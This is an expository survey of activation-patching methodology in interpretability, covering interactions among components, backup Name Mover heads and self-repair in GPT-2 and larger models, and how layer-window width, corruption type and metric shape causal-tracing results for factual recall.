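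*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the common practice of patching a set of components, seeing the output change, and calling the set "the mechanism". The paper argues that this experiment shows only that intervening on the set is one sufficient way to change the behaviour. Other sets might work equally well, and whether this set is necessary depends on what would have happened on a particular input without it. It recommends testing both restoration and removal as a practical step towards closing the gap between the evidence and the conclusion.

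Testing both restoration and removal still doesn't establish what a component contributes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes several claims about attention heads that are easily confused. A head may be necessary even when it is unclear what information it carries. Restoring an ablated head's own clean activation in the same prompt shows only that the damage is reversible in that prompt. To support a claim about the head's role, researchers should move its activation into a matched prompt that requires a different computation, and check that the answer shifts towards the source prompt's computation by more than it does in control experiments.

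Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting the interaction as a separate measurement. They do not recommend removing it from the scores, because a ranking by pure effect loses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Measuring the interaction takes fairly little compute, since the same clean and corrupted runs can be used for every component, and anyone who has already patched in one direction needs only one more run per component and prompt pair. A positive interaction does not show whether a component helps or hurts the model, since both induction heads, which help it, and Negative Name Movers, which hurt it, have positive interactions.

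Calling a component "responsible" seems most defensible when it scores highly both when restored and when removed, but few heads in the IOI circuit meet that standard. With ABC prompts, only four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads rank in the top ten both ways: Name Mover 10.0 and S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10. The rule is too strict to define a circuit, since it excludes head 9.9, which has the largest pure effect, and head 8.6, whose removal does the most damage. For those heads, a claim of responsibility is incomplete without the direction of the patch and the corrupted prompt.

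## Patching one component versus several together

Most patching studies score components one at a time, rank them, and treat the top-ranked ones as the group responsible for the behavior. This assumes that the effects of single components roughly add up, which they often don't. A head that scores zero when patched alone may be one of several that can perform the same function. Two heads with high scores may be successive stages of one path, so that removing the second has little further effect once the first is gone.

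### Three redundant components

Suppose components A, B and C carry the same signal, and the output is 1 as long as at least one of them is intact.

| Components removed | Output | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who removes components singly finds nothing, and testing every pair doesn't help. Only removing the triple has an effect.

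Restoring would find all three, since each is enough on its own, but in a slightly different circuit, neither restoring nor removing single components would find any of them. In this circuit, the output is 1 if A and B are both intact, or if C and D are both intact. Removing any one component leaves the other pair working, and restoring any one leaves its partner corrupted, so all four components score 0 both ways. Restoring A and B together has an effect of 1, and so does removing A and C together.

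Testing every group of components soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. On 1,000 prompt pairs, the triples alone would take 487 million runs, compared with 144,000 for single heads. There are about 2 × 10^43 groups of all sizes, so researchers who patch groups must decide in advance which ones to try.

### The joint effect and the sum of single effects

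Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that states exactly what the sum of single effects leaves out. Let Y(S) be the output metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with every component in the set S replaced by its corrupted activation, and let Y(∅) be the clean output. The effect of removing S is E(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S). For two components, the cross-interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects do not account for:

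X(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

For a group G of any size, the theorem gives:

E(G) = Σ E(M) + Σ X(T)

The first sum runs over the single components M in the group, and the second over every subset T with two or more members. For a subset of any size, the cross-interaction is:

X(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Y(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, including the empty one and T itself. In words, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every pair, triple and larger subset. With the three redundant components, the single effects and the pair corrections are all 0, and the correction for the triple is 1. If the output instead needed all three, each single effect would be 1, each pair correction −1 and the triple correction +1, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

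The theorem is an identity that holds for any network, and it does not predict how large the corrections will be. A group of 26 heads has 67,108,837 corrections, so researchers measure either their total or the corrections for a few chosen pairs. The theorem also gives no rule for dividing a correction among the components that share it.

When two components have a positive cross-interaction, the removal effect of each is higher once the other is gone, as with redundant components. When the cross-interaction is negative, the removal effect of each is lower once the other is gone, as with two stages of one route. The signs are reversed for the interaction between a single component and the rest of the network, which is negative for redundant components.

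### Removing 26 heads costs more than removing 144

The corrections are large in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed groups of heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with those from an ABC prompt and averaged the results over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

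Removing all the heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, removing only the circuit lowers it by 4.75, and removing only the other heads lowers it by 1.44. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is therefore 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded values. The drop is smaller when all the heads are removed than when only the circuit is, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The clean logit difference is about 3.6, so removing all the heads leaves almost no preference between the names, while removing only the circuit leaves the model favouring the wrong one.

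The 118 other heads thus have opposite effects in the two settings, so neither measurement alone describes what they do. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has also been removed.

Within the circuit, the 26 single-head removal effects add up to 5.66, which overstates the joint effect of 4.75 by 0.91. This fairly modest gap is the net result of corrections in both directions. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head, because the S-Inhibition heads pass on what the other heads supply. The largest is between heads 8.6 and 5.5, whose single effects add up to 2.30, although removing both has an effect of only 1.79.

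Adding up individual effects can also make an important pair of components look unimportant. Removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and removing Negative Name Mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25, so the two effects sum to almost zero. Removing both heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.60, because head 10.7 reduces it only about half as much once head 8.6 is gone.

MLPs show similar effects. On the task of choosing a later year, removing the MLP in layer 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined. Measuring the layers one at a time would therefore underestimate their joint effect.

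### How the backup heads came to light

After identifying the three Name Movers, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had further copies. They knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to the Backup Name Movers.

They then repeated their search for heads that write directly to the output with the Name Movers missing. Several heads that had contributed little were now among the main contributors. The two Negative Name Movers also did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, now helped. The researchers kept the eight heads outside the existing classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

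The eight heads behave differently. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and write much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names about equally, head 11.2 favours the first mention of the subject, and head 9.7 attends to the second mention and pushes the output away from that name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part.

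### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

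One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with later layers held fixed. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

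The later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs, and a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. This close fit suggests that these MLPs are counterweights, like the units that Ahmad and colleagues found.

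Because removing a whole layer is a large intervention, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

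Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. Even for a single head, the amount varied by token, from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution, so ablating the head sometimes improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as assuming that self-repair hides 70% of every effect, would therefore not recover a head's importance from the effect of ablating it.

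Some of the compensation does not come from any other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no attention or MLP after it, the change in the right token's logit is:

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

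Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens to which the head contributed most. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalization may account for 30% of self-repair. A low removal score is therefore weak evidence that a backup component exists.

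### Testing the backup heads

If a head backs up the Name Movers, removing it should have a larger effect once they have been removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight Backup Name Movers. The last column of the table below adds the cross-interaction to the effect in the intact model.

| Head | Behaviour | Removal effect, model intact | Cross-interaction with the Name Movers | Removal effect, Name Movers ablated |
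|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a Name Mover | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a Name Mover | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a Name Mover | −0.024 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a Name Mover | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.260 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | Favours the subject | −0.359 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | Writes against the subject | 0.336 | 0.028 | 0.364 |

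Three of the four heads that behave like Name Movers matter about as much whether or not the Name Movers are present. The two heads that change most when the Name Movers are removed, 10.2 and 11.2, do not closely resemble Name Movers. The effect of 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful.

Wang and colleagues measured something else, so this does not show that they were mistaken. Their cutoff was the size of a head's effect after the knockout, so a head whose effect stayed the same could meet it. They also counted only what each head writes directly to the output, and ablated with averages instead of activations from another prompt. Still, "backup" suggests a head that compensates when others are knocked out, and by this test the name fits heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 poorly.

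Negative Name Mover 10.7 responds more strongly than any of the eight. Its removal effect changes from −1.25 to 0.27 when the Name Movers are removed. Much of the apparent replacement in this circuit may therefore be a loss of opposition, as in the late MLPs of the Chinchilla model.

The size of the ablated group matters too. Head 11.2 has a cross-interaction of 0.008 with head 9.9, the strongest of the three Name Movers, but 0.596 with all three. A researcher who ablated only head 9.9 would have had no reason to suspect that head 11.2 could change its role.

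### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like these. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalized in 1973, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that patching relies on this theory and so has the same known difficulties with redundant causes.

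An effect is overdetermined when several causes act at once and each is enough to produce it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the simple test counts neither throw as a cause. Something similar could happen in a network if either of two neurons is enough to push a later unit close to its maximum. Removing one neuron then barely changes the unit's activation.

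In preemption, one cause acts first and keeps another from having an effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Researchers can look for these backup components by ablating the components they have already found and checking which others begin to matter, as Wang and colleagues did. This method has no starting point in cases of overdetermination, because removing any single component has no effect. Mueller concludes that finding the components in these cases may require searching over sets of them.

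Mueller also responds to the objection that a fast search is worth using even if it misses a few components. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single-component searches will systematically miss the more redundant kinds, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

It is less clear how often this happens. In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that promote the same answer usually have additive effects, so each component's effect is still measurable. The three-component example is therefore an extreme case. Partial redundancy, in which each component's score is too low but not zero, is better documented. It causes problems mainly when researchers discard every component that scores below a cutoff.

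### What single-head patching finds in IOI

For researchers who don't search over sets of components, Mueller recommends using more kinds of intervention and more varied data. Zhang and Nanda's single-head experiments show how much this helps. The table lists the heads that passed their two-standard-deviation cutoff in each of twelve settings, which corrupt the prompt with either other names or Gaussian noise.

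| Tokens corrupted | Corruption | Metric | Helpful heads detected | Harmful heads detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of subject | Names | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second mention of subject | Names | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second mention of subject | Names | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second mention of subject | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
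| Second mention of subject | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second mention of subject | Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Both names in first clause | Names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Both names in first clause | Names | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| Both names in first clause | Names | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
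| Both names in first clause | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Both names in first clause | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Both names in first clause | Noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Corrupting the names in the first clause usually identifies the two Name Movers that the other set-up always misses, but it misses all the S-Inhibition heads that the other set-up finds.

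Varying the settings helps, but all the settings combined detect only 11 of the 26 circuit heads, and none of those 11 is a Backup Name Mover or a Previous Token head. Lowering the cutoff would add some of the missing heads, but also heads unrelated to the task.

The probability metric misses some Negative Name Movers because probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, the original answer started at a probability of 0.03 and the detection cutoff was about −0.027, so the metric missed head 11.10, which scored −0.022. With ABC prompts, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and the metric missed both Negative Name Movers.

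### Scoring a set of heads directly

Wang and colleagues also tested sets of heads directly, using a criterion they call completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing about equally well. A circuit that lacks the backup heads fails this test when the Name Movers are removed, because only the full model can still do the task.

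This separated two circuits that otherwise looked equally good. A simpler circuit, without the backup and Negative Name Mover heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but fell well short of the model once the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit passed those tests but failed when they chose heads to remove one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and combined heads from several classes in ways that nobody has explained.

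A more recent method builds the set by its joint score from the start. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, require the same set of heads to pass a removal test and a recovery test. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They then measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two arbitrary answer words. The task has no right answer, and the aim is only to find the heads that carry the change in preference, Δ. The two scores are:

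removal = 1 − |Δ after ablating the set| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change produced by patching the set| / |Δ|

To measure recovery, they replace the heads' outputs with averages from the prompts with the opposite counts, in both directions, and average the two results. A score of 1 is perfect on either test, and overshooting lowers the recovery score. The search first shortlists heads by what their outputs contribute to the two answers. It then adds up to 12 heads one at a time, each time choosing the head that most improves the average of the two scores for the whole set.

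| Order of symbols | Heads in set | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | 7 on average | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

Li and colleagues also built sets of the same sizes by ranking heads on their individual recovery effects, so the gain from joint scoring can be measured. On the sum of the two scores, which has a maximum of 2, their method did better by 0.015 for one head and by 0.13 to 0.17 for the larger sets. Ranking single heads was therefore a reasonable approximation on this task, though the gap might be wider on a task with more redundancy. The search can also miss redundant heads, because it adds one head at a time from a shortlist based on individual scores. For example, if three components have an effect only when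 all three are patched, adding the first would not improve the score, so the search could miss them all.

Passing both tests does not show that the set works alone, because the rest of the model runs normally during both. A set that recovers the preference may depend on many heads outside it.

### Whether any large group looks important

One possible objection to group results is that a large enough group will always appear important. This is true by construction for the set of all components. Overwriting every activation in a clean run with its corrupted value reproduces the corrupted output, so the full set passes any removal test, and it passes any recovery test for the same reason. The IOI results lend the objection some support, since the 118 heads that Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit have a joint effect of 1.44, more than any single head in the model.

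But the results depend on more than the size of the set. The 26 circuit heads have more than three times the effect of the other 118, and removing them does more damage than removing all 144. Li and colleagues likewise found that, within small pools of candidate heads, adding another head lowered the joint score in 17 to 31% of cases.

The most direct control is to compare the group with random groups of the same size. Li and colleagues also matched the number of heads in each layer, since a head's layer affects how much it can change the output. Their random sets removed 2 to 7% of the effect, compared with 66 to 92% for the selected sets. The same comparison would be useful for groups of adjacent layers, which researchers often patch jointly in studies of factual recall.

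Random groups are not quite a fair comparison because the search chose the winning set from many candidates, and a long enough search will find some set that scores well by luck. One check is to test the set on new material. Li and colleagues took eight heads selected only on symbol prompts and ablated them while the model judged which of two states was supported by more written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. Another check is to rerun the whole search on data with shuffled labels. They did this 99 times for the randomly ordered symbols, the only condition with enough distinct prompts, and the real result was significant at p = 0.01.

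A group can also include heads that contribute nothing to its score. Wang and colleagues checked for such heads by testing whether each of the 26 heads made a difference when some other set of heads was removed. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This test is lenient, because 1% is small and the researchers could choose a different set of heads to remove for each head they tested.

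None of these controls shows that a group is the only one that would pass. In three runs of Li and colleagues' search on randomly ordered symbols, two of the selected sets shared only five-ninths of the heads that appeared in either one.

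## The width of the layer window in factual recall

Studies of factual recall usually patch a window of several adjacent layers at once and plot their joint effect at the window's middle layer. The best-known result from this method is the proposal by Meng and colleagues that MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL retrieve a fact while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their plot has a clear peak in the middle of the model, but the peak's height and how precisely it locates the effect both depend on the width of the window.

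### Single states and ten-layer windows

Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added random noise to the subject of each, using ten noise samples per statement. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored clean activations at one token position at a time and measured how much the probability rose. They call this procedure causal tracing.

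"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restores the residual stream one layer at a time. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had negligible effects, which the paper takes to suggest that the decisive information builds up over several layers. It therefore restores these outputs in windows of ten layers. The result plotted at layer 17, for example, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

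| Activation restored | Layers restored | Token position | Highest average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 15 | Last of subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Ten, plotted at 17 | Last of subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Ten | Last of subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Ten, plotted at 32 | Last of prompt | 8.0 |

Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 shows that the information has arrived by that layer, but not which layers supplied it. The MLP windows are better evidence about the source because they replace only what ten MLPs add to the stream.

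The largest gain from any window came from attention at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues considered strong effects there unsurprising because the prediction comes immediately after. They presented the peak at the subject's last token as the new discovery.

The MLP window that works best on average recovers about 35% of the lost probability. Choosing the best window and token separately for each statement raises this to about 82%. Some of the increase comes from picking the highest of many scores, but the location that matters most also differs between statements. For example, the token that triggers recall of the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" is "Windows", and recall of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters does not depend on the word "Electric".

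### Severing the MLPs

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs without a ten-layer window. As before, they restored the residual stream at the subject's last token in one layer, but they froze the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. If a clean state helps because later MLPs use it as input, freezing those MLPs should remove the benefit.

Freezing the MLPs reduced the benefit of restoring the clean state at the lowest layers, but only slightly at higher layers. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such transition. These results fit a process in which the early residual stream identifies the subject, the MLPs add facts about it, and the stream in later layers already contains those facts.

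The test supports a role for MLPs in the middle layers, but it can't single out one of them because it freezes all the later MLPs at that position together. The frozen outputs also come from a run with a noised subject, so they may add misleading information as well as withhold the right information. Some of the damage could therefore come from the conflict between a clean state and corrupted MLP outputs.

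Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that each middle-layer MLP receives an encoding of the subject at its last token and outputs properties of the subject. In their proposed mechanism, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

They added that no single layer in the middle range has a special role, and conjectured that any MLP in that range could store any given fact equally well. Their hypothesis is therefore about a range of layers, and the peak at layer 17 only marks the window with the largest effect. They found a similar pattern in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the effects peaked at different layers in different models.

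### What ten layers out of 48 can locate

A ten-layer window covers 21% of GPT-2 XL. To see what this does to a plot, suppose that the effects of single layers simply add up, and write e(l) for the effect of restoring layer l alone. Each plotted value is then the sum of ten such effects, and neighbouring values have nine of them in common. Moving the window up by one layer adds one effect and drops another:

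curve(l + 1) − curve(l) = e(l + 6) − e(l − 4)

The plot will therefore look fairly smooth even if the single-layer effects are very uneven. If layer 17 were the only layer with an effect, the plot would show a plateau from position 12 to 21, because the windows at those ten positions all include layer 17.

A peak can even appear at a layer that has no effect. Suppose that layers 13 and 22 each have an effect of 1 and the other layers have none. Only the window plotted at layer 17 contains both, so the plot has a value of 2 there and 1 at each of the nine positions on either side. Someone who took the peak as the mechanism's location would wrongly choose layer 17.

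A wide window can still distinguish the middle of the model from its two ends. The window extends only over layers, not token positions, so the finding that MLPs matter more at one token than at another has a much finer resolution than the finding about which layers matter.

Windows near the ends of the model are smaller because part of their range falls outside the model. In GPT-2 XL, the window plotted at layer 0 has six layers and the one at layer 47 has five, so the plot probably understates effects at both ends. The average MLP peak, at layer 17, is far enough from the ends to avoid this problem.

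### Joint windows against summed single layers

Zhang and Nanda tested whether a window's effect equals the sum of its layers' individual effects. They restored single MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, then added up the effects over the layers each window would cover. For a five-layer window centered at layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect from restoring a window's layers together.

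With the original study's noise corruption and probability metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five, and 1.59 times for windows of ten. The single-layer effects had a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Under other combinations of corruption and metric, that peak was weak or absent.

The ratio would be 1 if the layers' effects added up exactly. It could have been below 1, because restoring one MLP cleans up the input to the next. The effect of restoring a single layer can therefore include improvements in later layers, which the sum would count more than once. The joint effect exceeded the sum despite any such double counting, but the ratio alone does not show why.

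Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring a single MLP leaves the other MLPs in the window reading a largely corrupted residual stream and writing corrupted outputs. Restoring the whole window replaces all those outputs, so it may block corrupted information that a single patch lets through. Alternatively, the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone, such as greatly increasing the right answer's logit.

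A high joint score is consistent with both explanations, but they imply different things about where the model recalls a fact. If several layers carry out one computation, patching the window reveals a real mechanism that single-layer patching would miss. If patching the window mainly blocks corrupted information, some of its layers may contribute nothing to recall and matter only because their corrupted outputs interfere with it.

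### A gap with no interaction between layers

The joint effect can also exceed the sum when the layers don't interact, because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose that in the corrupted run the right answer has a logit of −5 relative to all other answers combined, which gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e^5), or about 0.007. Suppose also that restoring any one of five layers adds 1 to this logit, whether or not the other four are restored.

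| Layers restored | Logit | Probability | Joint gain in probability | Sum of single-layer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.034 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.056 |

Restoring all five layers together raises the probability by 0.493, almost nine times the sum of the gains from restoring each layer alone. In logits, the joint gain and the sum are both 5. Converting logits to probabilities also exaggerates the difference between neighbouring windows, so a broad peak in logits can look sharp in probability. A window that contains all five layers has 1.25 times the effect of a window with four of them in logits, but 1.88 times in probability.

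This probably accounts for part of the gap in GPT-2 XL, though the effect is much smaller at the average probabilities than in the example. At the MLP peak, the probability rises from 8.5% to 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. If ten layers contributed equally to this rise in logits, restoring them separately would give gains totalling 5.1 points, so the ratio of the joint gain to the summed gains would be about 1.27. Zhang and Nanda measured a ratio of 1.59 at this width, on a different set of prompts.

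Averages may understate the distortion, because some prompts start from a probability much closer to zero. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise on "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) from 0.923 to 0.001. From such a low starting point, restoring a single layer may barely change the probability even if it substantially raises the logit.

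Repeating the comparison with the logit difference can test this explanation, because that metric does not have this source of curvature. Zhang and Nanda tested several combinations of width, corruption and metric, including the logit difference, and report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed one. Curvature in the probability metric is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

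### Changing the corruption

The peak depends even more on how the researcher corrupts the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLPs at the subject's last token, after either adding noise to the subject or swapping in another one. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak nearly disappeared with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

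Meng and colleagues tested whether their results were sensitive to the corruption, but they only tried forms of random noise. They corrupted the token after the subject as well, drew the noise from a distribution matched to the model's token vectors, and tried uniform noise. The main pattern remained, though some effects were smaller. When they reduced the noise to a third of its usual standard deviation, the total effect became too small to distinguish the contributions of different activations. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular kind of noise, but it might still depend on using noise rather than another form of corruption.

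Noise does not always produce the stronger MLP peak. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J on addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as strong as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. These experiments restored one layer at a time, so the difference between corruptions does not require a window. Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and it would be too strong to say that noise creates the peak in factual recall.

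Swapping the subject also tests something somewhat different from adding noise. The corrupted run then contains a competing fact, such as the location of the Colosseum, which the restored MLPs have to override. With noise, they may only have to supply missing information. Restoring ten middle MLPs could be enough to do that but not to override a competing fact, so the two curves could differ even if both were accurate.

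### Changing the metric

With swapped subjects, the subject's last token stands out much more under probability than under logit difference. Zhang and Nanda also compared the two metrics using noise, again with windows of five MLPs. The table gives the effect at the subject's last token, summed over all layers, divided by the same sum for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
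|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last token. The original study used noise and probability, which give the last token a moderate advantage.

Adding noise gives a sharper peak across layers, but swapping subjects concentrates the effect more on the last token, so neither corruption gives the more localized result in general. Which one appears to support the hypothesis better depends on whether we are testing its claim about depth or its claim about token position.

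### Widths of one, five and nine

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with windows of one, five and nine layers. They compared noise with optimal ablation, which here replaces the subject's token vectors with a constant fitted to minimize the loss in performance. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested both methods on the rest. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and optimal ablation lowered it to 8.7%.

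The table gives the share of the lost probability that restoring windows of five layers recovered.

| Restored outputs | Noise | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| The same, average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

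For attention at the end of the prompt, optimal ablation gave a higher peak and a lower background than noise did. With optimal ablation, the best window, layers 30 to 34, recovered about 25 times as much as the average window around the middle of the model. With noise, the best window recovered only about three times as much as the average. Both methods used the same window width, so a blurred curve doesn't always result from a wide window.

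Under optimal ablation, restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, much more than restoring any other single layer. Layers 31 and 33 are inside the best five-layer window but had little effect on their own. From the five-layer result alone, a researcher might reasonably have assumed that all five layers contributed, or that layer 32 mattered most because it was in the middle.

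Meng and colleagues used windows because single-layer effects were too small to interpret. Li and Janson's results suggest that, at least for attention, the effects were small partly because the corruption was noise. A different corruption made the effects of individual layers visible without widening the window.

At width nine, the two corruptions also gave different results for attention at the subject tokens. Noise gave slightly positive effects throughout layers 0 to 30, while optimal ablation gave strong effects specifically in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. Even the widest window in the study could therefore separate two distant groups of layers, as long as the corruption didn't give every layer between them a small positive effect.

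The MLP results weaken the claim about the last subject token. Restoring MLPs there recovered 57% as much as restoring them at all subject tokens with noise, but only 32% as much with optimal ablation. Restoring more tokens will usually recover more, so the drop from 57% to 32% matters more than the fact that both are below 100%. Li and Janson conclude that earlier subject tokens may be more important than researchers had thought.

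### How the width moves the peak

Hase and colleagues examined window width in GPT-J on 652 facts that the model completes correctly. They traced MLP outputs and took the largest effect over all token positions at each layer. The effects grew as the window widened, as one would expect when a larger patch restores more of the clean run.

They also plotted the layer at which each fact's effect was highest. With windows of ten, many peaks clustered near layers 5 and 24. As they narrowed the window, the clusters moved outwards to the first and last layers. (They number GPT-J's layers from 1 to 28.)

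Hase and colleagues attribute most of this movement to clipping at the ends of the model. A ten-layer window plotted at layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while one plotted at layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. If a fact depends mainly on layer 1 and a little on layers 6 to 10, the window at layer 5 will score highest, even though layer 1 matters most. Methods for editing facts in GPT-J usually target layers 4 to 9, so clipping alone can move a fact's apparent location into the range where researchers edit.

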